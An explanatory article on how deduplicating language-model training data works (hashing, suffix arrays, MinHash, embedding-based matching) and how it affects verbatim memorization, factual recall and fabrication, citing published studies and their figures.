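# How deduplicating training data affects memorization, fabrication and factual recall in language models

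## Why training text is full of copies and why removing them matters

Deduplication is the removal of repeated text from a language model's training data, so that a passage that may have appeared thousands of times appears only once or a few times. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, where much of the text is repeated. Most teams that build such collections now delete some of the copies, because copies waste computation and because the teams expect a model to reproduce word for word the passages that are repeated most often. But a model also learns facts from this text, and if repetition helps it learn them, deleting copies could leave gaps that the model fills with false statements.

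### How a model learns from text

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English a token is often a whole word, but software splits words in other languages into more pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of a paper by Einstein.

The pretraining corpus is the text that developers first train a model on, before they teach it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Much of it usually comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes snapshots of the web, each containing billions of pages. Meta's first Llama model was trained on about one trillion tokens and its Llama 4 models on up to 40 trillion, according to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026).

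In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. It receives a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the context is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. The right answer is the token that comes next in the corpus, so nobody has to label the data. If that token is "all", the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make "all" slightly more probable in that position. The algorithm then repeats the process for the next token.

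Loss is the measure of error that these adjustments reduce. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.44 for the actual next token gives a loss of 0.82, a probability of 0.08 gives 2.53, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so a false sentence that the model predicts well has a low loss. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this kind of training has no way to enforce that the text a model generates is true.

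Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Suppose the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and the next word, "the", 0.77. The average loss over the two tokens is 0.54, and the perplexity is about 1.7. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers usually measure it on text they kept out of training. Two models' perplexities can be compared reliably only if both models split text into tokens in the same way.

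An epoch is one complete pass over the training data. Early large models mostly trained for a single epoch, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), but good human-written text has become scarce relative to the amount models need, and developers now reuse data more. A passage's exposure count is the number of times the model trains on it, which depends on both the number of copies and the number of epochs. A passage with 40 copies has an exposure count of 40 after one epoch and 120 after three.

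Copies matter because training reduces the average loss over the corpus. A passage that occurs a thousand times is counted a thousand times in that average, so it gets roughly a thousand times the weight of a passage that occurs once, usually without any developer having chosen to give it that weight.

### Where the copies come from

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a web dataset that deduplication cut by three quarters. The developers filtered spam and other unusable pages out of 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which left 38.7 billion documents. Deleting surplus exact copies reduced these to 12.8 billion. Two more rounds, aimed at near-copies of whole documents and at repeated stretches of text inside them, left 9.7 billion.

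Crawling itself produces a lot of the duplication. A page that stays the same for years can appear in many snapshots. A crawler can also reach the same page several times by indirect routes, which *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists as a cause of duplication alongside repeated licences and plagiarism.

Websites also repeat text themselves. Every page of a shop's or newspaper's site carries the same menu and copyright notice. The same legal wording appears on many sites because companies standardize it, and in the corpus behind the open model *K2-V2* (2025), the large clusters of near-duplicates usually held disclaimers or terms and conditions. Programs generate other pages by filling in a template. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from C4, a cleaned English corpus drawn from Common Crawl. Two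 pages advertise holiday flights in the same words, except that one has flights from Canada and the other from the USA, with different airports, a different starting month, and seven flights a week instead of six.

People also copy text when they quote speeches, repost articles, paste code, or publish a revised document next to the old one. News agencies distribute stories that many outlets print almost unchanged. These syndicated copies are a nuisance outside machine learning too. *Automating the Analysis of Public Saliency and Attitudes towards Biodiversity* (2024), a study of news coverage, compared every pair of articles published within two months of each other to find them.

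How often a text recurs gives a rough clue to its origin. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the repeated lines and sentences of a corpus by frequency and read samples by hand. The most frequent were mostly menus, licences, advertisements and automatic messages. Those with only a few copies were varied, including ordinary paragraphs, quotations, reposts, and text shared between versions of a document. They judged that another copy of a menu adds almost nothing, while rarer repetitions are more likely to contain something worth keeping.

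Lines that repeat only a few times also take up more of the text than lines that repeat often. After Wang and colleagues had removed duplicate documents, lines that occurred two to four times made up 21.8% of the text by length, compared with 11.1% for lines that occurred more than twenty times. So the most repeated lines, whose copies are easy to remove without loss, are the smaller share of the repetition that remains.

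Some repetition is deliberate. The Pile, a large English corpus from 2020, includes certain sources several times so that they count for more, a practice called upweighting. Accordingly, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) lists 139 million of The Pile's documents as belonging to clusters of identical text.

### Four sample texts

A program that counts repeated text can't distinguish between kinds of repetition that differ greatly in what a model could learn from them. Of the four examples that follow, the first two are based on real cases from Lee and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

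Lee and colleagues counted 61,036 verbatim copies of a single 61-word sentence in the training portion of C4. The sentence is a wedding advertisement that opens "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements" and recommends some wedding designs. The copies total about 3.7 million words, and those after the first add no new text.

Suppose 40 websites publish the same news agency report. Each site adds its own header, such as the name of a town or the agency's initials, but the text below it is the same. All 40 copies come from one reporter, so if she got a name wrong, every copy repeats the error.

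Suppose six pages give the birth date of a minor scientist, say a botanist born on 3 May 1871. Each page has a different writer, including a museum cataloguer, a local historian and the editor of a list of plant names, and no two pages share a sentence. Each page contains an independent statement of the fact, meaning a sentence that states it and was not copied from another text in the corpus. The writers may still have all relied on the same evidence, such as one parish register, in which case an error in the register would make all six pages wrong.

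The phone number is a private person's. It stands on a single page, perhaps an old forum post whose author has forgotten about it.

The wire story appears on 40 pages and the botanist's birth date on only 6, but the 40 pages all repeat one statement, while the 6 are independent statements. Software that looks for similar wording and keeps one copy would cut the wire story's facts from 40 exposures per epoch to 1 and leave the botanist's six pages alone. Software that compares meaning might treat those six pages as duplicates too, at least where they say little else, and cut them to 1. Neither kind would remove the phone number, because it has no second copy.

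### Memorizing a passage, recalling a fact, fabricating one

A model has memorized the wedding advertisement verbatim if, given the first twelve words, it continues with the other 49 exactly as they appear in the corpus.

Factual recall is a different ability. A model has it if it can give the botanist's birth date from its weights, without looking anything up, whether the request is a quiz question, a blank in a form, or in Spanish. The model can word the answer in any way, but it needs to have learned the link between the person and the date. Six differently worded pages at least give it a chance to learn that link independently of any one wording.

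A model that has not learned the date has usually still learned what birth dates look like. Asked the same question, it may answer "12 September 1868", which is fluent, correctly formatted and from a believable decade, but false. A plausible but false statement produced by a model is a fabrication. The literature mostly calls this hallucination, but definitions vary. Jurafsky and Martin define hallucination as generating factually incorrect text. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what language models memorize, applies the word to plausible content that nobody could infer from the training data or the prompt. A lucky guess is a hallucination under the second definition, but it is not a fabrication because it is true.

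The boundaries are less clear than the examples suggest. Hartmann and colleagues note that a model that has memorized a sentence stating a fact has also stored the fact, though only in a low-level form. That form may be of little use, because a model could complete the museum's sentence about the botanist and still be unable to say which botanist has a birthday on 3 May.

It is also hard to tell from a correct answer how the model reached it. Hartmann and colleagues mention that models can guess a person's nationality from the name, so a correct nationality is weak evidence that the model saw the fact in training. A correct ten-digit phone number is much stronger evidence, because a model has almost no chance of guessing it from ten billion possibilities. For facts in between, they suggest a counterfactual test, which involves removing every statement of the fact from the corpus, training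 a second model, and asking it the same question. If the second model still answers correctly, reasoning from other facts is a better explanation than memory. The drawback is that the test needs at least one more training run.

Recall is not always desirable. It is useful for a model to give the phone number of the emergency services, but it leaks personal data if it gives someone's number from a forum post. The two numbers have the same form, and next-token prediction does not distinguish between them.

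### Two expectations

Because training averages over every copy, a passage with a thousand copies gets a thousand times the weight, and training favors reproducing it exactly that much more strongly. Removing copies should therefore reduce verbatim copying. It should also save computation, since processing the ten-thousandth copy of the wedding advertisement takes as much computation as processing 61 new words. If surplus copies make up one percent of a 40-trillion-token corpus, they account for 400 billion tokens. Once a corpus holds one copy of everything, developers can also choose what to repeat instead of inheriting the repetition found on the web.

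Deduplication could instead increase fabrication by weakening factual recall. If repeated exposure makes a model more likely to reproduce a passage, it should also make the model more likely to recall the facts in it. If the wire story is cut to one copy, the model sees the names in it only once per epoch, among trillions of other tokens. If one exposure is too few, the model will recall those names badly, and because it can usually produce a plausible name anyway, it may fabricate more. Lee and colleagues argue strongly for deduplication but did not investigate its negative consequences. They named closed-book question answering, where a model must answer without consulting any document, as a task that requires memorization. They also suggested that, because a credit line often recurs across many pages, a program that deletes repeated strings might remove only the credit, and the model would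 learn the content without its source.

Both expectations could be right, because they mostly concern different texts. Nobody needs a model to recall the wedding advertisement, and any program that compares wording would keep the botanist's six pages. The expectations conflict over texts like the wire story, where many copies carry facts that have few or no independent statements. Deleting 39 copies of one wording would reduce recall of those facts only a little if models learn facts mainly from varied wording, but could reduce it a lot if the number of exposures matters most.

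The effect of removing copies is hard to measure because researchers don't really have a corpus free of repetition to compare against. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that even aggressively deduplicated corpora keep near-duplicate documents, paraphrased templates and pages with much the same content. An experiment that compares a deduplicated corpus with the original therefore tests the effect of reducing repetition rather than eliminating it, and the size of the reduction depends on what the software counted as a copy.

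## What counts as a duplicate and how duplicates are found

An exact duplicate matches another text character for character or token for token. A near-duplicate matches another text except for small changes, such as a different name, date or page header. A semantic duplicate has the same content as another text but in different words or another language. Each definition can apply to a whole document or to a passage inside one. Software that compares whole documents misses a paragraph copied into an otherwise original page.

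Applied to the four sample texts, the definitions give these answers:

| Sample text | Exact duplicate? | Near-duplicate? | Semantic duplicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding advertisement, 61,036 copies | The sentence is, but the pages around it may differ | Only where the rest of the page matches too | Only where the rest of the page matches too |
| Wire story on 40 sites | The body is, but the full pages are not | Yes | Yes |
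| Botanist's birth date on 6 pages | No | No | Possibly, if the pages contain little else |
| Private phone number on 1 page | No | No | No |

### Hashing documents

Hashing every document is the most efficient way to find exact duplicates. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size. Identical texts always give the same number, and with a good function such as SHA-256, different texts practically never do. Software can therefore read the corpus once, record each new hash, and delete any document whose hash is already recorded.

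Hashing can remove most of a raw web crawl. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an English corpus that the Chinese company Meituan built from twelve years of Common Crawl. Hashing alone cut it from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

This method misses near-identical copies because one extra comma gives a completely different hash. The 40 copies of the wire story have different headers, so they have 40 different hashes and all of them stay in the training data.

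Hashing smaller pieces helps only partly. RealNews, a corpus of news articles, was deduplicated by hashing the first 100 characters of each article and dropping any article whose hash had already appeared. This also misses the wire story, because the header falls within those 100 characters. C4 was deduplicated by hashing spans of three sentences, but the wedding advertisement remained, presumably because the sentences next to it varied.

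### Suffix arrays: finding repeated passages

To find a repeated passage wherever it occurs, Lee and colleagues used a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. Their example is the word "banana", which has six suffixes. In alphabetical order they are:

| Starting position | Suffix | Opening letters shared with the row above |
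|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | – |
| 4 | ana | a |
| 2 | anana | ana |
| 1 | banana | none |
| 5 | na | none |
| 3 | nana | na |

The suffix array is the left-hand column, 6 4 2 1 5 3. Sorting puts suffixes that begin alike next to each other, so any string that occurs twice appears at the start of neighboring rows. The longest repeated string here is "ana", which starts at positions 2 and 4. The software finds it by comparing each row with the one above, so it doesn't have to compare every position with every other.

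The procedure joins all documents in a corpus into one long sequence, sorts its suffixes, and scans the sorted list for neighbors that start with the same 50 or more tokens. When two documents share such a passage, the software deletes it from one of them. Lee and colleagues built the 1.5-terabyte suffix array for C4, a 350-gigabyte corpus, in just under 12 hours on a 96-core machine. Deduplicating the text took less than another hour.

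"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" bases its 50-token threshold on how often strings of each length recur. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are very common because people constantly reuse short phrases, and the frequency curve bends at about 10. A reading of sampled 25-token matches found no false positives, and the paper doubles that length for safety. It argues that two people rarely express an idea in identical words unless one copied the other or both quoted the same source. This holds for long passages, but two people can easily write a short phrase such as "was born on 3 May 1871" independently.

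The method also misses any copied text shorter than the 50-token threshold. It finds the wedding advertisement, which is 61 words long, and the body of the wire story. But in LM1B, a benchmark made of single news sentences, 90% of the documents are too short for the method to detect, even if they are exact copies of each other.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* compares three ways to handle repeated passages: cutting them out, which can leave a gap in the middle of a page; dropping the documents that contain them; and keeping them but excluding them from the loss. In models with one billion parameters (the adjustable weights), the average score on three language tasks was 43.5 without deduplication. Cutting raised it to 47.2, dropping documents raised it to between 47.8 and 48.0, depending on the rule, and excluding passages from the loss raised it to only 45.8. The developers chose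 cutting because dropping whole documents would have left them short of text.

### MinHash: finding pages that almost match

MinHash compares whole documents by the short word sequences they share. The software breaks each document into overlapping sequences of, usually, five words, called 5-grams. The similarity of two documents is then the number of distinct 5-grams they have in common divided by the number that occur in either. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity:

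$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The sentences "the botanist was born in Leeds in 1871" and "the botanist was born in York in 1871" have four 5-grams each. They share only "the botanist was born in", out of seven distinct 5-grams, so their similarity is 1/7, or 0.14. Changing one word can alter up to five 5-grams, which lowers the similarity much more in a short text than in a long one. If two copies of a 400-word wire story have different ten-word headers, they share 396 of 416 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.95.

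Computing this for every pair is out of the question. C4's 360 million documents form about 65 quadrillion pairs. MinHash replaces each document with a short signature, in these steps:

1. A hash function gives every 5-gram in the document a number, and the software keeps only the smallest.
2. It repeats this with many different hash functions. The list of smallest numbers is the document's signature.
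3. It divides the signature into r bands of b numbers each.
4. If two documents have identical numbers throughout at least one band, they become a candidate pair.

The method works because of a convenient fact about the smallest number. Among all the 5-grams in either document, each is equally likely to get the lowest hash. The two documents have the same minimum only if that 5-gram belongs to both, and the probability of this is exactly s. All b numbers in a band therefore agree with probability s to the power b, and at least one of the r bands agrees with probability

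$$P(\text{candidate}) = 1 - (1 - s^b)^r$$

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 hashes each, or 9,000 hashes per document. For a pair with a similarity of 0.8, one band agrees with probability 0.8²⁰, about 0.0115. The chance that all 450 disagree is 0.9885⁴⁵⁰, about 0.005, so the software finds the pair with probability 0.995. At a similarity of 0.7, one band agrees with probability of about 0.0008, and the probability of finding the pair falls to 0.30.

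A much cheaper setting comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8, or 112 hashes, and aimed at documents that are at least 75% similar. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, kept those numbers for a corpus in more than a thousand languages, where even forming 5-grams takes extra work because Chinese and Thai, among others, don't put spaces between words. The formula gives these probabilities:

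| Similarity s | 450 bands of 20 | 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | over 0.9999 | 0.9996 |

Both settings separate similar pairs from dissimilar ones, but the larger signature does so more sharply. The order of the two numbers also matters. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports 20 buckets of 450 hashes, the reverse of Lee and colleagues' setting. Taken literally, the reported setting would find a pair with a similarity of 0.99 only about one time in five, making it useless for near-duplicates. The developers probably swapped the numbers, since they say their settings are mostly identical to those of Lee and colleagues.

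In the last step, the software links every matching pair of documents, treats each connected group as a cluster, and normally keeps one document from each cluster. FineWeb keeps one at random, and FineWeb2 also records how many documents the cluster had.

### Misses and false matches

With 14 bands of 8, the software misses about 8% of pairs whose similarity is 0.8. This hardly matters for the wire story, because each of the 40 pages needs to match only one of the other 39 to join the cluster. Misses matter more in small clusters. If a cluster has only two pages and the software misses the match, both copies stay in the corpus. Most of the clusters that Lee and colleagues found in C4 were this small, with 1.8 million containing only two pages.

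A false match deletes text that exists nowhere else. If two pages of equal length have a similarity of 0.7, they share about 82% of their 5-grams, so close to a fifth of the deleted page may be missing from the one that is kept. That fifth could include a correction or an added paragraph. At this similarity, the FineWeb setting treats more than half of all pairs as duplicates.

Lee and colleagues checked every candidate pair to guard against false matches. They computed the true Jaccard similarity and, if it was above 0.8, the edit similarity, which is one minus the share of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one document into the other. A pair counted as duplicates only if the edit similarity was also above 0.8. One pair of pages just at that limit advertised parking near different restaurants, Pop Tacos and Il Sole, in nearly the same words.

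Clustering can group documents that aren't duplicates, even when every pairwise match is correct. Suppose a crawler saved a page in 2013, 2018 and 2023, and an editor revised it between visits. The 2013 and 2023 versions may each resemble the 2018 version but not each other. All three still end up in one cluster, and if the software keeps only the 2013 version, the corpus loses everything added after that.

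### How much duplication the methods found

Lee and colleagues ran both methods on four corpora. The columns below use different units because MinHash removes whole documents and the suffix array removes passages.

| Corpus | Near-duplicates, share of documents | Repeated 50-token strings, share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
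| LM1B (single news sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The high figures for RealNews come largely from articles that several news sites carried with slightly different formatting, like the wire story. Both RealNews and C4 had already been partly deduplicated, so these rates cover only the duplicates that the earlier hashing missed. Of the documents that MinHash removed from C4, 77% contained at least one duplicate passage that the suffix array also found.

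The measured duplicate rate depends on the software as much as on the corpus. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that MinHash with Lee and colleagues' settings shrank The Pile by 30%, while MinHash followed by the suffix array shrank it by 45%. The same combination removed 7.6% of C4 and 60.8% of another web corpus, OSCAR, in a version whose publishers had left deduplication to the user.

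### Comparing meaning

None of these methods finds translations or paraphrases. To find those, developers use embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions are, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In 2023, Abbas and colleagues brought this idea to deduplication with SemDeDup. Such methods typically delete a document if its cosine similarity to another exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.95.

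Li and colleagues added such a step to CuraWeb because MinHash had left two kinds of repetition. After filtering, MinHash had cut their corpus from 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion. Some of the remaining pages were later crawls of the same address, with text changed just enough for MinHash to miss them. Others came from templates, such as tax rates by jurisdiction, salary calculators for each state, and reference sheets for color codes. Some of these template clusters contained hundreds of thousands of documents. MinHash handles templates badly when the changed values are scattered. For example, changing ten isolated words in a 400-word page lowers the Jaccard similarity to 0.78.

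A fixed threshold is unreliable because documents with high cosine similarity often aren't duplicates. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label pairs of documents and compared its labels with similarities from the embedding model EmbeddingGemma-300m. By those labels, 37.5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more were false matches, as were 54.5% of pairs between 0.95 and 0.96 and 85% of pairs between 0.90 and 0.92. False matches are especially likely among technical pages, which share so much vocabulary that two pages on different problems can look alike.

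Their remedy, soft deduplication, usually requires more than one match before deleting a document. Each match adds penalty points, from 2 for a similarity just above 0.90 up to 8 for one above 0.99, and the software deletes the document once it has 10 points. A separate, stricter rule removes very close pairs within the batch being processed. The false positive rate fell from 37.5% to 28.0% in the top range and from 54.5% to 29.7% between 0.95 and 0.96.

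The semantic step reduced the corpus further, to 6.42 billion documents, and models trained without this step did worse on benchmarks. Pages on science, technology, engineering and mathematics fell from 25.1% of the documents before the step to 19.5% after it. Combined with the document counts, these shares imply that the step deleted more than a third of the technical pages but only about 13% of the others. Many of the deleted pages may have been calculators and conversion tables of little value, but Li and colleagues don't separate those from articles, so it's hard to tell how much real technical writing was lost. They later raised the technical share to 33.6% by favoring such pages when they sampled the final corpus, though this did not restore the deleted pages.

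Even template pages that differ only in their values can state different facts, though Li and colleagues call them semantically equivalent. Two pages might give the tax rates of different counties in otherwise identical words, and each may be the only page in the corpus with its figure. If so, merging them removes a fact from the corpus. A developer might reasonably accept that for color codes, but the software applies the same rule to any set of pages built from a template, including a museum's catalogue entries.

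### Do models treat paraphrases as copies?

Whether semantic duplicates need removing depends partly on how they affect the model. If a translated page trains the model in much the same way as a second copy of the original, a corpus full of translations is more repetitive than its wording suggests. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* reports three experiments on this question.

The first compared gradients. A document's gradient is the list of adjustments to the model's weights that would reduce the loss on that document fastest. If two documents have gradients pointing the same way, training on one also reduces the loss on the other. The researchers took 1,000 educational web texts and altered each by replacing 5% of the characters, dropping 5% of the words, capitalizing every other letter, or using Google to translate the text into Chinese, French or German. They then measured the cosine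 similarity between the gradients of the original and the altered version, and compared it with the similarity for pairs of unrelated English texts.

In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more aligned than those of two unrelated English texts, because they mostly reflected surface features such as the language or capital letters. In stronger models, the gradients of altered versions were consistently more aligned with those of their originals than the gradients of unrelated texts were. This difference was barely detectable early in training. It became clear with more training, and in fewer steps for larger models. In this sense, the same corpus becomes more repetitive as the model improves. But this comparison only shows that altered versions are more similar to their originals than unrelated texts are. A text and its translation still have different gradients,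 while exact copies have identical ones.

A simple model in the paper shows what partial alignment would do. Suppose a corpus contains n documents that express K different meanings equally often, and let ρ be the alignment between two texts with the same meaning, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The number of documents that provide independent training signal is then roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

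If a million documents express 100,000 meanings, a model with ρ = 0 learns from all million as if they were unrelated. At ρ = 0.5 the documents are equivalent to about 167,000 independent ones, and at ρ = 1 to about 91,000. The formula assumes that texts with different meanings don't overlap, so it's better as an illustration than as an estimate for a real corpus.

To find out how common such texts are, the researchers computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from a corpus that its builders had already deduplicated. They drew samples of between 10,000 and 100 million documents and found each document's nearest neighbor within its sample. Neighbors get closer as a sample grows. Up to about a million documents, the average gap between neighbors followed a power law, shrinking by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in sample size. Beyond ten million, it shrank much faster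 than the fitted law predicts. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, this faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that sample size.

This suggests that small samples underestimate how much near-repetition a large corpus holds. It is less certain how much of that repetition is real duplication, because the researchers used the embedding model EmbeddingGemma-300m, and Li and colleagues found that over a third of the closest matches from that model were false. Some of the near neighbors are probably different pages on the same subject.

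In the third experiment, the researchers trained models on limited pools of 100,000 to 100 million unique documents, sampling at random so that documents recurred. The models had from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and larger models trained on proportionally more text. Even with small pools, the smallest models did about as well as models trained on practically unlimited unique text. The limited-pool models' loss on held-out text exceeded that of the unlimited baseline by more as model size increased. A developer who tested only small models would miss this effect.

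This result arises partly because a model ten times larger was trained on ten times as much text, so it was trained on each document in the pool ten times as often. The researchers found that accounting for this reuse alone could badly underpredict the loss in the worst case, the largest model with the smallest pool. They take the remaining gap as a sign that larger models are also more sensitive to repetition. With both effects included, their formula predicted the losses with an average error of 0.8%.

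The researchers used exact copies in this experiment as a stand-in for semantic duplicates, because models small enough for them to train don't recognize semantic duplicates well. They called this a worst case. The result is evidence that exact repetition harms larger models more under these conditions. The gradients make it plausible that paraphrases and translations do similar harm in a large model, but the researchers didn't train one to test this.

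### Copies and independent statements

A copy differs from an independent statement in where the text came from, which none of this software can measure. The software measures wording or estimates meaning, and developers infer the origin from that.

A long passage in identical words is good evidence of copying, for the reason Lee and colleagues gave, but different wording is much weaker evidence of independence. A website can paraphrase the wire story, or run it through a translation program, and the result shares no 50-token passage with the original. It is still not independent, because its facts came from another text in the corpus, along with any mistake in the name. The paraphrase might still be useful to a model, since it presents the same fact in a new sentence. Independent origin and varied wording are therefore separate properties, though they often occur together.

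The six pages with the botanist's birth date have both properties, so only a method that compares meaning could merge them. Whether it does depends mostly on what else the pages contain. If the local historian's page is a long account of a village that mentions the botanist once, its embedding reflects the village and the page won't be merged with the others. If all six are short entries with a name, two dates and a profession, they could easily have a cosine similarity of 0.97.

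At that similarity, a fixed threshold of 0.95 would keep one page out of six. Soft deduplication gives 6 points for each such match, so it would keep two if the software took the pages one at a time. But soft deduplication can also delete more pages than the fixed threshold. At a similarity of 0.93, it gives 3 points per match and would delete two of the six pages, while the fixed threshold would keep all six.

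Merging the six pages could also remove a safeguard against error. Suppose one of the writers mistyped the birth year as 1817. The typo may barely change the page's embedding, as the tax pages with different rates suggest, so the software would put that page in the same cluster as the other five. Before the merger, five pages give the correct year and one gives 1817. If the software keeps one page at random, there is a one in six chance that 1817 is the only birth year left in the corpus.

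## How copies in the training data lead to word-for-word memorization

The more copies of a passage the training data contains, the more likely a model is to output it word for word, and the likelihood can rise much faster than the number of copies. Estimates of this effect depend on how researchers measure copying, and the same model can score high on one measure and low on another.

### Three measures of copying

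One way to measure memorization is to let a model generate text without a prompt and then search the training data for long strings that match. This gives a rough estimate of how much the model copies when nobody is trying to make it copy, but it finds only the passages that the model produces readily.

Another test gives the model the opening of a training passage, the prefix, and checks whether the model continues it exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage extractable if the model reproduces it when prompted with the tokens that precede it in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, choosing the most probable token at every step. This test finds passages that would hardly ever appear unprompted, but only someone who has the training text can run it.

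Researchers can also compute the probability of a passage directly, without generating anything. They multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the passage's tokens, each in the context of everything before it. If the product is p, a user who asks for n continuations of the prefix gets the passage at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) counts a passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it exceeds a chosen minimum, on the grounds that a training passage almost never exceeds that minimum unless the model has memorized it. This test is closer to ordinary use than greedy decoding, because many deployed models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities.

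Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example where the measures give different results. They gave a 12-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family a 50-token prefix. Greedy decoding matched the next 36 tokens of the passage. At the 37th, the correct token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from the passage and did not return to it. When the model instead sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it produced the whole 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time. The prefix test records a failure, although a user who samples four times this way has about an even chance of getting the passage.

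The measures also disagree widely across many passages. On 10,000 passages from a collection of Enron emails, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters continued 1.3% exactly under greedy decoding, but a user with unlimited attempts could extract 9.04% by sampling. That user would need about 17 attempts per passage before 1.3% of the passages had an even chance of appearing, so with few attempts, sampling yields less than greedy decoding. The choice of measure can also change which model appears to copy more. Pythia 1B copied more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, another open model, under greedy decoding but less under sampling.

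Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails that were not in the training data, to check whether any text would appear by luck given enough attempts. Even with a very large number of attempts, under 1% of these emails had a one-in-ten chance of appearing, compared with over 5% of the training emails.

### Training on deduplicated text

Lee and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4, a second on C4 without the near-duplicates that MinHash had found, and a third on C4 without the repeated 50-token strings that the suffix array had found. They generated 100,000 unprompted samples of up to 512 tokens from each model and counted a token as copied if it belonged to a 50-token string that appears verbatim in the training data.

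| Training data | Copied tokens after 1 epoch | Copied tokens after 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one epoch, deduplication had reduced copying by a factor of 10 or 14, depending on the method. Assuming every sample ran to its full length, the original model produced nearly a million copied tokens, and the model trained on data without repeated strings produced about 71,000. After the second epoch, the reductions were smaller, at factors of 6 and 9. The models trained on deduplicated data copied more than before, perhaps because they had seen each passage twice, but this doesn't explain why the original model copied less. Only one model of this size was trained on each dataset, so some of the change may be noise.

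The models copied far more often when prompted. When Lee and colleagues gave the original model the first 32 tokens of training documents that had duplicates, it continued over 40% of them nearly verbatim (edit similarity above 0.8). The models trained on deduplicated data also reproduced text from these documents more often than from documents without duplicates, which suggests that the deduplication software missed some copies.

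Deduplication did little harm to the models' predictions of other text. On held-out C4 pages with no near-copy in the training data, models trained on each of the three datasets had similar perplexity. The deduplicated models did worse on held-out pages that did have near-copies there, but the original model had an advantage because it had trained on those copies. On Wikipedia, removing repeated strings lowered the large model's perplexity by almost 3 points. By comparison, perplexity varied by about 1 point when Lee and colleagues trained smaller models several times from different random starting points.

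These figures cover all copied text, harmful or not. Lee and colleagues counted phone numbers, stock phrases and famous quotations, and noted that much of what they saw was fairly harmless.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues used the prefix test to measure what makes a passage extractable. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on The Pile, the corpus the models were trained on. A random sample would have contained hardly any heavily repeated passages, so they grouped passages by number of copies, up to about 900, and drew 1,000 from each group for each of ten passage lengths. They then gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly.

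Three things increased extraction, each roughly in proportion to its logarithm:

- **Copies.** Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but did so often for highly repeated ones. The 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of passages with 100 copies when it had 150 tokens of context.
- **Model size.** Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages that the model completed.
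- **Prompt length.** The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, so some of these completions could have been correct without memorization. To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different web corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, common phrases and repetitions of a few tokens, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of GPT-Neo's completions therefore depended on the text being in its training data.

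These percentages come from a sample with many repeated passages, so they don't describe the whole corpus. In a random sample of The Pile, the 6-billion-parameter model completed only about 7% of passages word for word, even with 950 tokens of context. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the model had memorized at least 1% of the corpus.

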